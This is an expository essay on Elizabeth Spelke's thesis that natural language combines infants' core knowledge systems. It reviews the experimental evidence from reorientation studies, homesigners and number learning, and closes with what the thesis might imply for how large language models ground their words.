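# Elizabeth Spelke's thesis that language combines core knowledge systems, and what it means for large language models

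## Core knowledge and the claim that language combines it

Elizabeth Spelke is a developmental psychologist at Harvard University who studies what infants know before they can talk. She argues that babies start out with a few separate mental systems, which she calls core knowledge systems. In her account, each system represents a single kind of thing, such as objects or places, and other animals have these systems too. They work automatically and unconsciously, and continue to do so in adults.

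If chicks and monkeys share these systems, the systems alone cannot explain why only humans cook, write laws or do physics. Spelke's combination thesis attributes the difference to natural language, which lets humans join representations from different core knowledge systems into new concepts. On her account, other animals have much the same systems but lack this general way of combining them.

Spelke argues that language joins core knowledge systems through composition, which builds the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Composition lets an English speaker understand a sentence that nobody has said before. It is also why the thesis bears on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, chiefly by predicting what comes next. An LLM learns the language that Spelke says does the combining, but it starts without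 a baby's core knowledge. It is a separate question whether an LLM's words have grounding, meaning a connection to the things in the world they are about.

For about 20 years, Spelke looked for core systems that only humans have, expecting those to explain human intelligence. She gave the idea up because animals kept performing as well as infants. Adult rhesus monkeys kept track of hidden objects at least as well as babies did. Desert ants that had foraged far from the nest walked straight home, accurate to within two degrees in direction and ten percent in distance. She set out her later view, that language combines the core systems, in "What Makes Us Smart? Core Knowledge and Natural Language", a chapter of *Language in Mind* (2003), edited by Dedre Gentner and Susan Goldin-Meadow. Spelke is the sole author, although some catalogues, including a publications page for Gentner, wrongly list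 the two editors as co-authors.

She has since revised the argument. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017) ties the learning of natural number to nouns, number words and the rules for forming noun phrases. *What Babies Know* (2022) presents the argument at book length. *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) summarizes the book and comes with 25 commentaries and her response.

### The six systems

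The book counts "at least six" systems: places, objects, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings. In the 2000s Spelke listed four (objects, agents, number and places) and, tentatively, a fifth for social partners. The count may change again, since nine of the 2024 commentators argue for additional systems.

Psychologists can say that babies, adults and chicks have the same system mostly because they share its signature limits, the characteristic mistakes or blind spots that turn up wherever the system does. Spelke's précis describes one that Fei Xu and Susan Carey found for objects. They showed ten-month-olds a screen from which a toy duck and a child's shoe came out in turn, on opposite sides and never together. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised to see one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe were different, because they had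 looked longer while the objects were coming out than infants did when both objects were shoes. Yet when there were two screens with a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects. The object system tracks objects along continuous paths through space and does not treat a change of shape or colour as a change of object.

The table lists one limit for each system and some of the animal evidence. Most of it comes from the 2024 précis and its commentaries, and the rest comes from the 2003 chapter.

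| System | What it represents | Some other animals that show it | A signature limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that hold together, move on unbroken paths and affect one another on contact | Newly hatched chicks, rhesus monkeys | Infants can follow only about three at once |
| Places | Distances and directions in the surrounding layout | Rats, mice | Rats and toddlers who have lost their bearings search by the shape of a room and ignore the colour of its walls |
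| Number | Approximate sizes of sets of things or events | Fish, pigeons, rats, monkeys | Success depends on the ratio: six-month-olds tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 12 |
| Forms | The shapes by which animals recognise kinds of thing, plants perhaps above all | Little direct evidence so far | Captures shape, but not the distances and directions that guide navigation |
| Agents | Beings that cause their own movements and act efficiently toward goals | Newly hatched chicks | Newborns attend equally to the moving body of a human and of a hen |
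| Social beings | Beings who engage with one another, share experiences and form lasting bonds | Infant apes and monkeys | Newborns attend equally to the direct gaze of a human, a monkey and a sheep |

The evidence is stronger for some of these rows than for others. Spelke says the case is clearest for objects, places and number, and that the form system is the least studied. She says researchers have no consensus on social beings, and she offers her system for them as a hypothesis. Even for number, she cautions in her response to the commentators that nobody yet knows whether the imprecision comes from the number system itself or from the perceptual and memory systems on either side of it.

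### Why the systems do not combine unaided

In the 2003 chapter, Spelke describes four limits on core systems. Each system represents only some of the things around the child and guides only some of the child's actions. Its inner workings are largely closed to the rest of the mind, and its representations do not readily combine with those of other systems.

Spelke's argument depends on the core systems being isolated from one another, and experiments on number illustrate this isolation. Infants who watch an experimenter put objects into boxes one at a time can tell that a box of three holds more than a box of two. They fail with eight against four, even though the ratio is easier, because the object system can track hidden objects only up to about three. When infants see arrays of dots in plain view, they can tell 8 from 16 even if the experimenter varies the size and spacing of the dots,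 but under such controls they fail to tell 2 from 3. The object system represents individuals and a second system represents sets, but neither represents a set of individuals.

By 2024 Spelke explained this more definitely, arguing that the systems compete for attention. Dan Hyde and Spelke recorded electrical activity at the scalp while adults watched short runs of dot arrays. With one to three dots, the signal associated with attention grew with the number of dots, and a change of number from one array to the next produced no special response. With 8 to 24 dots, the signal stayed the same size, but a change of number did produce a response. Infants showed the same two patterns. Hyde and Justin Wood then arranged the display so that adults could not attend to each dot individually, and the large-number response appeared for one to three dots as well. So the number system can handle small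 sets, but the object system ordinarily interferes with it. On this account, an infant can represent either the objects in front of her or their numerical magnitude, but not both at once.

Spelke thinks the systems for agents and for social beings compete in the same way. Nine-month-olds smile at an adult who copies their aimless gestures but not at one who copies what they do with an object. She infers that a young infant reads each movement either as an action with a goal or as a social gesture. She suggests that the systems compete because core systems work by simulation, much as a video game's physics engine computes where every object will be a moment later, and running a simulation uses up attention. She is tentative about this, and says that nobody has proposed a detailed model of the social system.

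Competition alone does not show that language overcomes it. Denis Tatone and Barbara Pomiechowska, in one of the 2024 commentaries, point out that adults have the same trouble. When adults watch one character take an object from another who does not react, they tend to see the action as simply picking something up and ignore the character who lost the object. Tatone and Pomiechowska conclude that understanding any action involves choosing between competing interpretations. If they are right, language may make a joint representation possible but not automatic.

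### From words to a new concept

In 2003, Spelke proposed a four-step mechanism. Each core system produces its own representations, and words attach to these one at a time. Grammar then joins the words, whichever systems their meanings came from. The meaning of the phrase follows from its parts and their arrangement.

Spelke's worked example is the phrase "left of the blue wall", which describes where someone has hidden a toy. She begins with "left". The place system already distinguishes left from right. A toddler who sees a toy go into the corner to the left of a long wall will look to the left of a long wall, and so will a rat looking for food. The child therefore has something purely geometric for the word to attach to, which involves lengths and sides but not colour.

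A child can learn the words "blue" and "wall" from vision, which represents the colours of surfaces and other properties of things separately from the geometry an animal uses to regain its bearings. At this point the child has all the components, but they are in separate systems, and nothing she has learned about "left" involves the colour blue.

English grammar then supplies rules for combining words. An adjective can modify a noun, "the" can single out one thing, and "left of" can take any noun phrase. None of these rules depends on which mental system supplied the meanings. In Spelke's deliberately silly example, something lies to the left of a house where a happy old man cooked a 14-pound turkey for Thanksgiving. Words for people, emotions, numbers and events can all appear in the phrase that follows "left of".

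The last step needs no new learning. In a notation close to that of formal semantics (Spelke works in plain English), the result is:

LEFT-OF( the x such that WALL(x) and BLUE(x) )

In the phrase "left of the blue wall," "wall" refers to walls and "blue" to blue things, so "blue wall" refers to things that are both. "The" narrows this to the only blue wall, and "left of" gives the region to its left. A child who knows these words and the rules for combining them can understand the phrase the first time she hears it and use it to decide where to look. In the experiments that prompted the argument, disoriented rats and toddlers did not combine information about color with information about space.

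The phrase "left of the blue wall" joins a core representation of place with colour, which comes from ordinary vision and is not one of the six core domains. It shows language combining different mental systems, but it is not a pure case of combining two core systems.

Number is a better example. Spelke argues that to understand "two", a child must represent a set made up of one individual, another individual and no more. The object system supplies the individuals and the number system supplies the set. The child has to connect the word "two" to both, which would explain why children who can already recite the count list take so long to learn what "two" means. Once she has learned "two" and "three", she can notice that the step between them adds one individual and also makes the set larger. If she generalises this to every step in the count list, she has number concepts far beyond what either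 system can represent. Composition alone does not supply that generalisation, because the child has to guess that a pattern she has seen over the first few words holds for all of them.

### What Spelke added after 2003

The 2003 account relied on grammar and on fairly late achievements, since children master "left" and "right" in their own speech at around six. The later version starts much earlier in childhood. In the précis, Spelke suggests that the first new concept is that of a social agent, someone whose action on an object is also directed at another person, and that infants form it at about ten months, when they begin to understand acts such as offering a toy. The likely prompt is speech like "Look, a duck", which both invites the baby to share something and names an object. She leans toward language as the cause but treats the question as open. In her response to the commentators,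 she also allows that infants could learn a weaker concept of social agents through general learning, without language. They would understand social agents as people whose gestures predictably come before or after certain actions.

Spelke also argues that words should be good at combining representations that otherwise compete, because they package information economically. If a core system has to run a simulation to represent a duck's movements, while the word "duck" refers to the duck without one, then two words can be combined in a phrase even when two simulations would interfere with each other. She offers some indirect support from English prepositions. "In" and "on", which draw only on the object system, are short and unstressed, while "between", "beside" and "above", which she thinks draw on more than one system, are longer and stressed. This pattern fits her proposal, though many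 things influence the length of a word.

Spelke also argues that language helps children find useful concepts. A mind that can combine concepts freely can form far too many. With 100 basic concepts, it can form a million three-concept sequences, nearly all of them useless. Spelke calls this "the curse of a compositional mind". A conventional language helps because generations of speakers have already picked out the useful combinations. People talk mostly about what they find useful, so the most common words mark useful concepts, and children learn those first. People also keep to what is relevant, so a child meets each concept in the kind of situation where it helps. Languages also shorten the expressions their speakers need often. For example, Alan Turing wrote of "computing machinery" in 1950, and people now say "computer".

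In the later theory, language is both a medium for joining representations and a guide to the combinations worth having. Spelke predicts that deaf children who use homesign, a gesture system that a child invents without access to a conventional language, will learn their culture's concepts more slowly than children who learn an established language. Homesign may let them combine representations, but it lacks the inherited guide to which combinations are worth having.

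Tatone and Pomiechowska question how the first speakers could have formed the concept of a social agent if infants form it by listening to speakers who already have it. Spelke's 2003 argument suggests one answer, because it attributes the power to combine concepts to the human language faculty rather than to anything other speakers have worked out. On that reading, the first speakers could have slowly combined concepts without an existing vocabulary to guide them.

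### Objections and replies

The oldest worry is that the argument is circular. Philosophers associate this worry with Jerry Fodor, though Spelke's chapter does not name him and calls it the nativist's objection. To learn the word "cow", a child has to connect the sound with cows, so she must already be able to think of something as a cow. The same goes for every word, so language would let people express the concepts they already have but not gain new ones.

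Spelke grants nearly all of this. She agrees that a child learns "left" by matching it to a concept the child shares with rats, and that a child who cannot represent "left of the blue thing" cannot learn that concept, from language or from anything else. But Spelke says the child does not have to learn it. The child learns the parts, each of which she could already represent, and the rules for combining them, and these give her the meaning of the whole. Spelke calls this a "magical property" of natural languages.

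The reply works against the claim that every new concept must be learned separately, but it is less decisive against a stricter version of Fodor's point. If the child can compute what the phrase means, some part of her mind must be able to hold that meaning. A critic can say that this part is a language of thought, an inner code that was there before English and that English merely expresses. Spelke must therefore hold that the combined meaning first exists in natural language, or in the faculty behind it. The logic of composition cannot settle this without evidence about whether people and animals without language, or adults whose language system is busy, can make the same combinations. The claim that language guides thought is less vulnerable to this objection, because a mind that already had every possible combination available would still need help choosing among them.

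Susan Carey, Spelke's colleague at Harvard, accepts much of the core knowledge account but disagrees about the format of core representations. She holds that they are iconic, or image-like, as perceptual representations are, while concepts are sentence-like. A picture of an empty table shows no dog, but nothing in the picture means "not". If core systems produce only images, putting two of them side by side yields a more complex image, never a thought that could be true or false. Carey concludes that core knowledge belongs with perception, and that the mind needs at least one further innate system with a sentence-like format.

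Spelke replies that images and sentences are not so sharply divided. On the theories of vision she favours, the brain works somewhat like a graphics program, whose code is language-like and whose output is a picture. She makes a similar argument about how the brain represents places. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier on a familiar route, it pauses, and its place cells, neurons each tuned to a particular location, fire in sequences that match the other routes to the goal. Each sequence simulates a journey and has a separate part for each spot along the way. She also distinguishes core knowledge from perception, because perception improves with practice and reaches consciousness, whereas core knowledge keeps the same limits from infancy on and stays unconscious.

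Spelke's evidence from rats shows that a core representation can have discrete parts in an order, but not that it can have anything that works like "not" or "all", which Carey says are missing. This gap matters less to the combination thesis than it might seem, because both Carey and Spelke look to language for sentence-like structure. Carey suggests that learning a language depends on a seventh core system, one for language, and Spelke says that studies of homesign accord with this. Carey's objection is a bigger problem for the second step of the mechanism, where words attach to core representations. If those representations are images, a child who attaches the word "left" to one of them has to pick out a single relation from a whole scene, and Spelke says little about how a child does that.

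The philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence raise a different objection, that six systems are too few. Their list of what must be innate includes a universal grammar, basic metaphysical distinctions, exact small numbers, and some way of marking a state of affairs as possible rather than actual. They also reject the idea of a "curse of a compositional mind", arguing that the more concepts a child is born with, the easier the rest will be to learn.

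Spelke partly concedes the point about possibility. A rat's brain activity differs between imagining a route and travelling one, and simulated sequences occur even in animals that have never gone anywhere. She therefore says that a sense of the possible may well be innate, but she thinks it builds on the place system. She does not change her position on the curse. She agrees that a machine with unlimited time would find every concept in the space, but a child has only a few years. If the child's inborn repertoire must suit any culture, it cannot specify which combinations her own culture relies on, so she learns these from the speech around her.

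The strength of Spelke's reply depends on what the extra innate structure would be. More basic concepts would give a child more combinations to search, which favours Spelke. But inborn preferences for some combinations over others would narrow the search, and nothing in her argument rules those out. Her reply also gives a reason to expect only that learning would be slow without a shared language, which is much weaker than the 2003 suggestion that the combinations would hardly form at all without language.

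## Experiments on whether combining needs language

If language lets people combine representations from separate systems, people who cannot use it should fail at tasks that need a combined representation, even when they have both parts. Psychologists have looked for such failures mainly in tasks where people must find a hidden object after losing their bearings, and in tasks where they must keep track of an exact number of things.

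### The room with one blue wall

In a reorientation task, a disoriented person or animal must find an object hidden in a room. Ken Cheng introduced the method with rats in 1986. Suppose the room is rectangular and the object is in a corner with a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. The diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement, so the shape of the room only narrows the search to those two corners. If one of the short walls is blue, its colour distinguishes the correct corner from the other.

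Linda Hermer and Spelke reported in 1994 that toddlers ignore the blue wall. *Modularity and development* (Hermer and Spelke, 1996) describes a longer series of experiments, in which they compared 16 students with 16 toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. The room measured about 1.2 by 1.9 metres, with white felt walls and an identical red panel in each corner. The students watched an experimenter hide some keys behind a panel, then closed their eyes and turned around at least ten times. For the toddlers, a parent hid a toy, covered the child's eyes and turned the child around at least four times. The table shows where each group looked first on each of the first three trials, for a total of 48 searches per row.

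| Group and room | Correct corner | Diagonally opposite corner | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, all-white room | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, one blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Toddlers, all-white room | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Toddlers, one blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |

Most of the toddlers' searches went to the two corners that matched, which shows that they used the shape of the room. The blue wall did not help them choose between those two corners. Another 16 toddlers did no better when the landmarks were a toy truck and a toy bear. Adults rarely made mistakes when the room had the blue wall. All 12 adults whom the experimenters questioned mentioned the wall's colour, and they tended to describe the hiding place in relation to it. In the white room, many of them thought they had been guessing.

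The adults could have succeeded without combining shape and colour. Hermer and Spelke pointed out that an adult could think of the object as left of the blue wall, but could also remember separately that the corner had a certain shape and that it was near something blue. Only one corner fits both descriptions, so the two separate memories would be enough to find it. A square room with one coloured wall is a stricter test, because all four corners have the same shape and two of them touch the coloured wall. To choose between those two, a person has to know whether the object is at the wall's left or right end.

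Hermer-Vazquez (the same Linda Hermer) gave children aged five to seven a test of this kind in a square room with one red wall. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) summarise the results in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*. Children who themselves said phrases using "left" and "right", such as "left of the orange one", tended to find the object, while those who didn't searched at chance. Age, nonverbal IQ and vocabulary size did not predict success.

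Understanding of spatial language did not predict success either. This is a problem for Spelke's mechanism because, on her account, a child who understands "left of the blue wall" already has the combined meaning, even without ever saying the phrase. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation cannot show whether the words improved the searching or both depended on something else that was maturing.

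### Adults who talk while they search

To test whether combining depends on language, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues studied adults during verbal shadowing, which means repeating speech aloud while listening to it. Shadowing keeps the language system busy, so it should block any combining that depends on language. Sixteen students shadowed a recording of political newspaper articles while they did the reorientation task in a rectangular room with one blue wall. They kept to the two corners with the right shape but chose between them as if all the walls were white. When they stopped shadowing, they used the blue wall again.

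Repeating speech also takes attention and memory, so the researchers needed a control task that was just as hard but did not involve language. They had another 16 students clap along to a rhythm that changed every eight beats. In a separate check, students searched a screen for a letter L among Ts while following either speech or a rhythm, and the rhythm was at least as distracting. Yet students who clapped during the reorientation task still chose the correct corner more often than any other, and they relied on the blue wall more than students who repeated speech did.

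To test whether the students who were shadowing had missed the blue wall, the researchers hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white wall opposite, then carried both walls out of the room. Twelve students who were shadowing speech picked the wall of the right colour with high accuracy. They had noticed and remembered the colour but lacked a way to combine it with direction. Shadowing also stopped people from combining colour and direction when they were not disoriented.

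This is the best experimental evidence that adults use language at the moment of combining, but it has not held up well. Even in the original study, clapping made students worse at using the blue wall than they were with no second task, so the difference between speech and rhythm was one of degree. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, in *Spatial reorientation*, moved the test to a large square room and found that shadowing speech did not stop adults from using nongeometric features. Ratliff and Newcombe, in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), found that shadowing had a weaker effect than in the original study and that a nonverbal spatial task could also disrupt reorientation.

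Unclear instructions may explain part of the original result. In the first experiment, the researchers told students only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* reports that shadowing disrupted reorientation only when the instructions were unclear and the room contained distracting visual information. Repeating nonsense syllables had about the same effect as repeating meaningful prose, although only the prose has meanings to combine. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues found their effect again when an experimenter tapped on the walls and squeaked a toy frog as she hid it, so unclear instructions may not fully explain the result. But if combining place and colour depended on language in general, the effect should not vary this much with the room and the instructions.

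Evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, supports the same conclusion. Bek, Blades, Siegal and Varley (2010), in *Language and Spatial Reorientation*, found that people with severe aphasia could still use a landmark together with the shape of a room. Their difficulty with language was lasting and much more severe than any that shadowing produces. This result counts against the view that adults need language each time they combine place and colour. But the participants had grown up with language, so the result does not show whether children need language to begin combining the two.

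### Animals, larger rooms and the reply from association

Other animals can also use colour and landmarks when they are disoriented. Hermer and Spelke acknowledged in 1996 that disoriented chicks use both kinds of information to look for food. Monkeys and fish have succeeded too. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) note that training, rearing conditions and motivation affect whether animals use landmarks.

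The size of the room also matters. Shusterman and colleagues cite a series of studies, including Amy Learmonth's from 2002, in which children used landmarks much more readily in a room four times as large as Hermer and Spelke's. In *Why size counts* (2008), Learmonth, Newcombe and colleagues pursued the comparison to challenge the idea that children rely on geometry until they acquire spatial language at about six. Vocabulary cannot explain the difference, because a child knows the same words in both rooms.

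Defenders of the original conclusion can reply that a landmark may guide a search without being combined with geometry. An animal can learn that food is near the blue wall without representing the food as left of the blue wall. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues relied on this distinction when they moved the walls out of the room, because associating the sticker with a colour was enough to solve that task.

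The reply protects the claim that toddlers and rats reorient with a system that registers only shape, but it weakens the evidence from adults. If a fish can find the correct corner of a rectangular room by using shape and a separate association with colour, so can an adult, and the adult's success no longer shows that she combined shape and colour. Anyone who gives this reply must also explain why toddlers in the small room did not do the same.

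Results are mixed, then, in the most important tests, where nearness to the landmark is not enough to find the target. Children's success in the square room correlated with their use of "left" and "right", but adults in Hupbach's study used features in a square room while shadowing speech. Nardini, Atkinson and Burgess (2008) found that young children could use differences in wall brightness in a square room, although they did only slightly better than chance.

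Spelke has also stated the thesis in a way that allows for animals' successes. In lecture slides from *Core Knowledge and Cognitive Development* (2008), she says that all animals combine representations slowly and piecemeal through general learning, while humans use language to combine them rapidly and productively. The success of trained fish is consistent with this version. Testing it would require comparing how fast different species learn and how far they generalise, which most reorientation studies do not measure.

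### Signers of a new language

Researchers have compared deaf adults in Nicaragua who had similar backgrounds but had learned different amounts of spatial language. Nicaraguan Sign Language arose in the 1970s, when deaf children met in new special schools. The first group of signers had no consistent way to mark left and right, and those who arrived about ten years later learned a more developed version. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, tested both groups as adults. The second group, then in their twenties, did better than the first, then in their thirties, at finding an object after being turned around. They also did better when the experimenters rotated a tabletop model of a room.

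Signers who consistently marked left and right did better when disoriented. Success with the rotated model was instead correlated with consistently mentioning the "ground", the reference object that something is next to or on. The comparison between the two groups of signers is better evidence than the children's data, because both groups had learned the language at the same age and the group that did worse had more years of experience finding their way around.

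The signers' mistakes fit Spelke's account less neatly. If people without the words fall back on the system they share with rats, the first group's errors should have been in the diagonally opposite corner. According to National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, their errors were spread evenly across the three wrong corners. They also found the task hard and took a long time over it. Signers with consistent spatial signs clearly searched better, but the first group's errors do not show an intact geometric system working alone.

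Children without a conventional language also have trouble with spatial reasoning. Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, studied deaf children in Istanbul who communicated by homesign. Five homesigners produced no gestures for relations such as "on" and "in". A second group of homesigners did worse than hearing children at matching positions between two spatial layouts, though they had done as well as the hearing children on a different cognitive task. This result supports a role for language in spatial thinking, but it does not show that language combines two core systems, because the task tests relations within a layout.

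IC, a deaf boy who grew up with almost no contact with a sign language, did badly on spatial tasks but well on number tasks. Gentner and colleagues report that he could not express in gesture that a cat was on top of a dog, and that he failed a navigation task after being disoriented. But Spelke reports that he had learned number words from Portuguese Sign Language and combined them with gestures for objects. He passed every test of exact number except for facts that children learn by rote in school, such as seven times six. He is only one person, but his results suggest that people need words for the particular subject, such as space or number, and may not need a rich language overall.

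### How children come to understand exact number

An experiment by Véronique Izard shows that young children who do not yet have exact number can keep track of which objects are in a set without understanding that swapping one for another leaves the number unchanged. Children just under three put five or six finger puppets on a tree with six branches. The puppets then went into a box to sleep, and the children had to return them to the tree. If six had gone in, the experimenter secretly removed one, so that a child could never find more than five. Children searched longer when there should have been a sixth puppet, which showed that they distinguished five from six. They still did so when one puppet left the box and came back, but not when a different puppet that looked just the same took its place.

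In 2017, Spelke proposed that children get from there to exact number by learning noun phrases, in four steps:

1. They learn nouns for kinds of object, such as "dog" and "cup", by drawing on the core systems for objects, agents and forms.
2. Expressions such as "the dog and the cat" let them refer to sets of distinct individuals, and they learn "two" and "three" partly from such phrases.
3. They connect these phrases with approximate number, so that "three dogs" means exactly three individual dogs and also a larger set than "two dogs".
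4. They build phrases for bigger sets, such as "three cows and two horses" or "two groups of three", and realise that these sets have exact sizes too.

Susan Carey gives counting a much larger role. In her account, children first memorise the count list as a string of words with almost no meaning. They learn "one", "two" and "three" by keeping track of individual objects, then notice that each word in the list means one more object than the word before, and generalise to the rest of the list. The sense of approximate number plays no part until later. The account in Spelke's 2008 lecture also ended with a generalisation over the count list, so her later account is a change of view.

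Spelke argues against Carey that children do not learn how a list's members are ordered by reciting it. Even some adults who have lost their sense of approximate number after a brain injury have to count up from one to say whether six is more than five. Julian Jara-Ettinger's study of the Tsimane, an Amazonian people in Bolivia, is also evidence against giving counting the central role. Among children aged 4 to 11, some could count but did not understand that adding or swapping one object has exact effects on number, while others understood this without being able to count.

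The noun-phrase account explains some odd results from teaching children number words. Yi Ting Huang, Jesse Snedeker and Spelke used pictures of dogs to teach "three" to children who already knew "two". The children could then find three dogs in new pictures, but when asked for three sheep, they pointed at random to cards with three or more. Sara Cordes taught other children with the phrase "three animals", and they applied "three" to new kinds of animal. Spelke suggests that children are right to be cautious, because a group of five animals may also be a group of three dogs and two pigs.

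Still, the result with sheep is a problem for the combination thesis. These children knew "sheep" and had just learned "three", yet they could not work out "three sheep". The thesis implies that knowing the words and the rules is enough to understand a new phrase. Evidently children can understand a word in new combinations only once they understand it apart from the phrases in which they learned it, and the thesis does not explain how they reach that understanding.

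### Adults without number words

Spelke describes a study by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) of four deaf adult homesigners in rural Nicaragua, who earned money, recognised written numerals and could make change. When an experimenter tapped one of them on the arm up to three times, the person tapped back the same number. For larger numbers, their answers were only approximately right. They struggled with these trials, as though they knew an approximate answer was not good enough, but never used their fingers to keep count.

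A memory test helps explain why. The homesigners remembered sequences of their own gestures for objects and actions as well as other people remembered words. They did worse with number gestures, and worse still as the numbers grew. Spaepen and colleagues suggested that five raised fingers were more like the same word repeated five times than a single word for "five".

These results show that using money and living among people who count do not by themselves give a person exact number. Spelke's and Carey's accounts both predict that the homesigners would fail, because they had neither number words nor a counting routine, so the results do not favour either account. The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, are a better test. They have words for one, two and three, can combine number words, and have no counting routine of their own. In a computer-animated version of the puppet task with 9 to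 11 puzzle pieces, they kept track of exact number, including those who could not count in Portuguese. Spelke calls this result only suggestive, because those adults may have learned something from neighbours who could count. The central step of her account is that children who know "two" and "three", but not "five", can understand "three dogs and two cats" as an exact number, and she says that nobody has tested whether they do.

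### A medium for combining or a help in learning

Language could matter in two ways. Adults might use it each time they combine representations, as the shadowing experiments seemed to show. Or children might need it to form new concepts that they can later use without language.

Evidence from adults' brains counts against the stronger claim. Spelke cites a study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) of people with aphasia who had trouble with sentences whose meaning depends on word order but could read mathematical formulas with a similar structure. Brain imaging also shows little activity in language regions while people work on numerical problems. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) extend the argument to logic, planning and reasoning about other minds, and conclude that the brain's language network is not needed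 for most kinds of thought.

Spelke replied to the evidence on number in 2017. She noted that the people with aphasia had kept their number words and could still combine them, so they had not lost what her account requires. She also suggested that language may give children access to the number system but contribute little to adults' mathematics. In her 2008 slides, she had listed activity in language areas during exact arithmetic as support for her view, but her later position does not depend on that activity.

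The reply is reasonable, but it gives up part of the original claim. If an adult can think about exact number while the language network is quiet, some other part of the mind must be able to hold the combined concept. The adult may still have acquired that concept through language. But the adult evidence then doesn't support the claim that language is the medium of combination, which has to rest on evidence from children and from people who never learned a full language.

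Other kinds of thinking raise the same difficulty. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024), in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge*, cite remembering a past event, playing chess and imagining an object turning. Each combines information from several core systems, and although people can describe all three in words, none is inherently linguistic. They conclude that language is only part of the medium in which people combine core knowledge.

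Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, agrees that these activities need more mechanisms than her book described, including ways to simulate events and to tell simulations from reality. She places these mechanisms at the interface between core knowledge and memory, planning and thought. She does not say whether they can form new combined concepts without language. If they can, language is not the only way to form such concepts. She also cites experiments in which animals, and human adults in a virtual environment, failed to combine boundaries and landmarks into a single representation. The adults could speak, so having a language did not guarantee that they would combine the two.

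Susan Goldin-Meadow studies homesigners, children who invent their own language, and questions whether children need to learn a language from other people. Spelke accepts that homesigners could prove her wrong about the concept of a social agent. If they come to understand giving a present as both an action on an object and a social act, she writes, then "Goldin-Meadow wins", and what matters is having a language, whether learned or invented. That result would contradict Spelke's account of how infants first get the concept from the speech around them, but not the combination thesis, because homesign is still a language.

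## What the thesis implies for models trained on language

Spelke proposed the combination thesis to explain how children think, and her published remarks about machines are brief. In the prologue to *What Babies Know*, she writes that animals can learn almost any regularity by slowly gathering evidence that one event signals another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. She says AI has sped up some of this general learning. The biggest machines beat people at chess and Go because they process more information than anyone could take in over a lifetime. Young children learn quickly and flexibly how their surroundings work, using far less information.

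Spelke contrasts how machines and children learn and how much information each needs. She does not say that a machine could never arrive at the same concepts as a child. She writes that even the most capable machine will never see a perfect circle or count to infinity, but she says the same of people, who form the concepts anyway. Spelke and Blass (2017), in *Intelligent machines and human minds*, call the project of building such machines central to understanding human intelligence.

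Knight (2020), a journalist who wrote about Spelke's work, made some stronger comparisons in *It's Called Artificial Intelligence—but What Is Intelligence?*, an article for Wired. He wrote that babies can do things "beyond the reach of any AI" and that even the most powerful systems could not grasp that people cause changes in their environment. These were his own judgements, made more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

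Spelke does not mention LLMs in the prologue or in her 2024 response to commentators, and no public statement by her about them has been found. Any conclusion about LLMs is therefore other people's inference from her theory, and they have to defend it.

### Joining words without the content

In Spelke's thesis, core knowledge systems supply content and language combines it. An LLM trained only on text may gain whatever combining ability language provides, but it has no core system for objects or places to connect its words to.

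A child can connect the words in "left of the blue wall" to things she already represents, whereas an LLM has learned how people use those words alongside other words. On a pessimistic reading of the thesis, an LLM can form the phrase correctly, and even use it sensibly in a story, without representing any place the phrase refers to.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, describe a similar division in the human brain. They argue that the brain's language system recognises words and composes a meaning for the sentence, but that this meaning is shallow, because it comes only from knowing how people talk. For example, language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Deep understanding requires the language system to pass information to other brain systems, which build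 models of minds, objects and places. Their clearest example of shallow understanding alone is an early LLM such as OpenAI's GPT-2.

That list of minds, objects and places overlaps with Spelke's, though the main text mentions neither her nor core knowledge. In Spelke's account, separate systems feed into language, which combines their outputs. Casto and colleagues focus mainly on what language sends out to separate systems, but they think information probably flows both ways, so both accounts can be true. However, if a person understands a combined phrase only after other systems have processed it, language plays a smaller part in thinking than Spelke proposed in 2003.

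The weakest step is the claim that deep understanding always requires other systems. Casto and colleagues say the evidence is clear in one case, thinking about what other people believe. A region on the right side of the brain responds when someone reads about a character's beliefs, even if nobody asks about them. The evidence is thinner for objects and places. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a sentence, which makes the claim hard to refute.

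Even if the claim holds for people, it doesn't follow that a model trained on text must stay shallow. Casto and colleagues accept that such models can develop brain-like specialisations, some for language and some for other kinds of thinking. A large network might therefore build some of the systems it would lack on the pessimistic reading.

The first half of the thesis is also hard to apply to machines. In Spelke's account, infants need language to combine concepts because their core systems are isolated and compete for attention. A neural network does not start out with those systems or the barriers between them, so this reason does not carry over to a network trained only on video, for example.

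### Why text may be a poor source of core knowledge

The pessimistic reading holds only if an LLM cannot recover the missing content from text. Spelke's work suggests why recovering it might be hard. In her book, she argued that people never express core knowledge in language. Speakers can leave it unsaid because everyone has it, and they cannot put it into words because it is unconscious.

Spelke herself has struggled to find the right words for infants' concepts. In 1978 she told a senior colleague, Henry Gleitman, about her first findings on how infants perceive objects. He answered that her babies saw "schmobjects" at best, since infants know almost nothing about the chairs, cups and cars that adults think of when they hear the word "object". Spelke agrees, and writes that she has found no good solution. She uses ordinary words and tells readers they are welcome to think "schmobject"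 instead.

If core knowledge goes unsaid, the text LLMs learn from should contain few direct statements of it. For example, people rarely write that a cup is still on the table after they leave the room.

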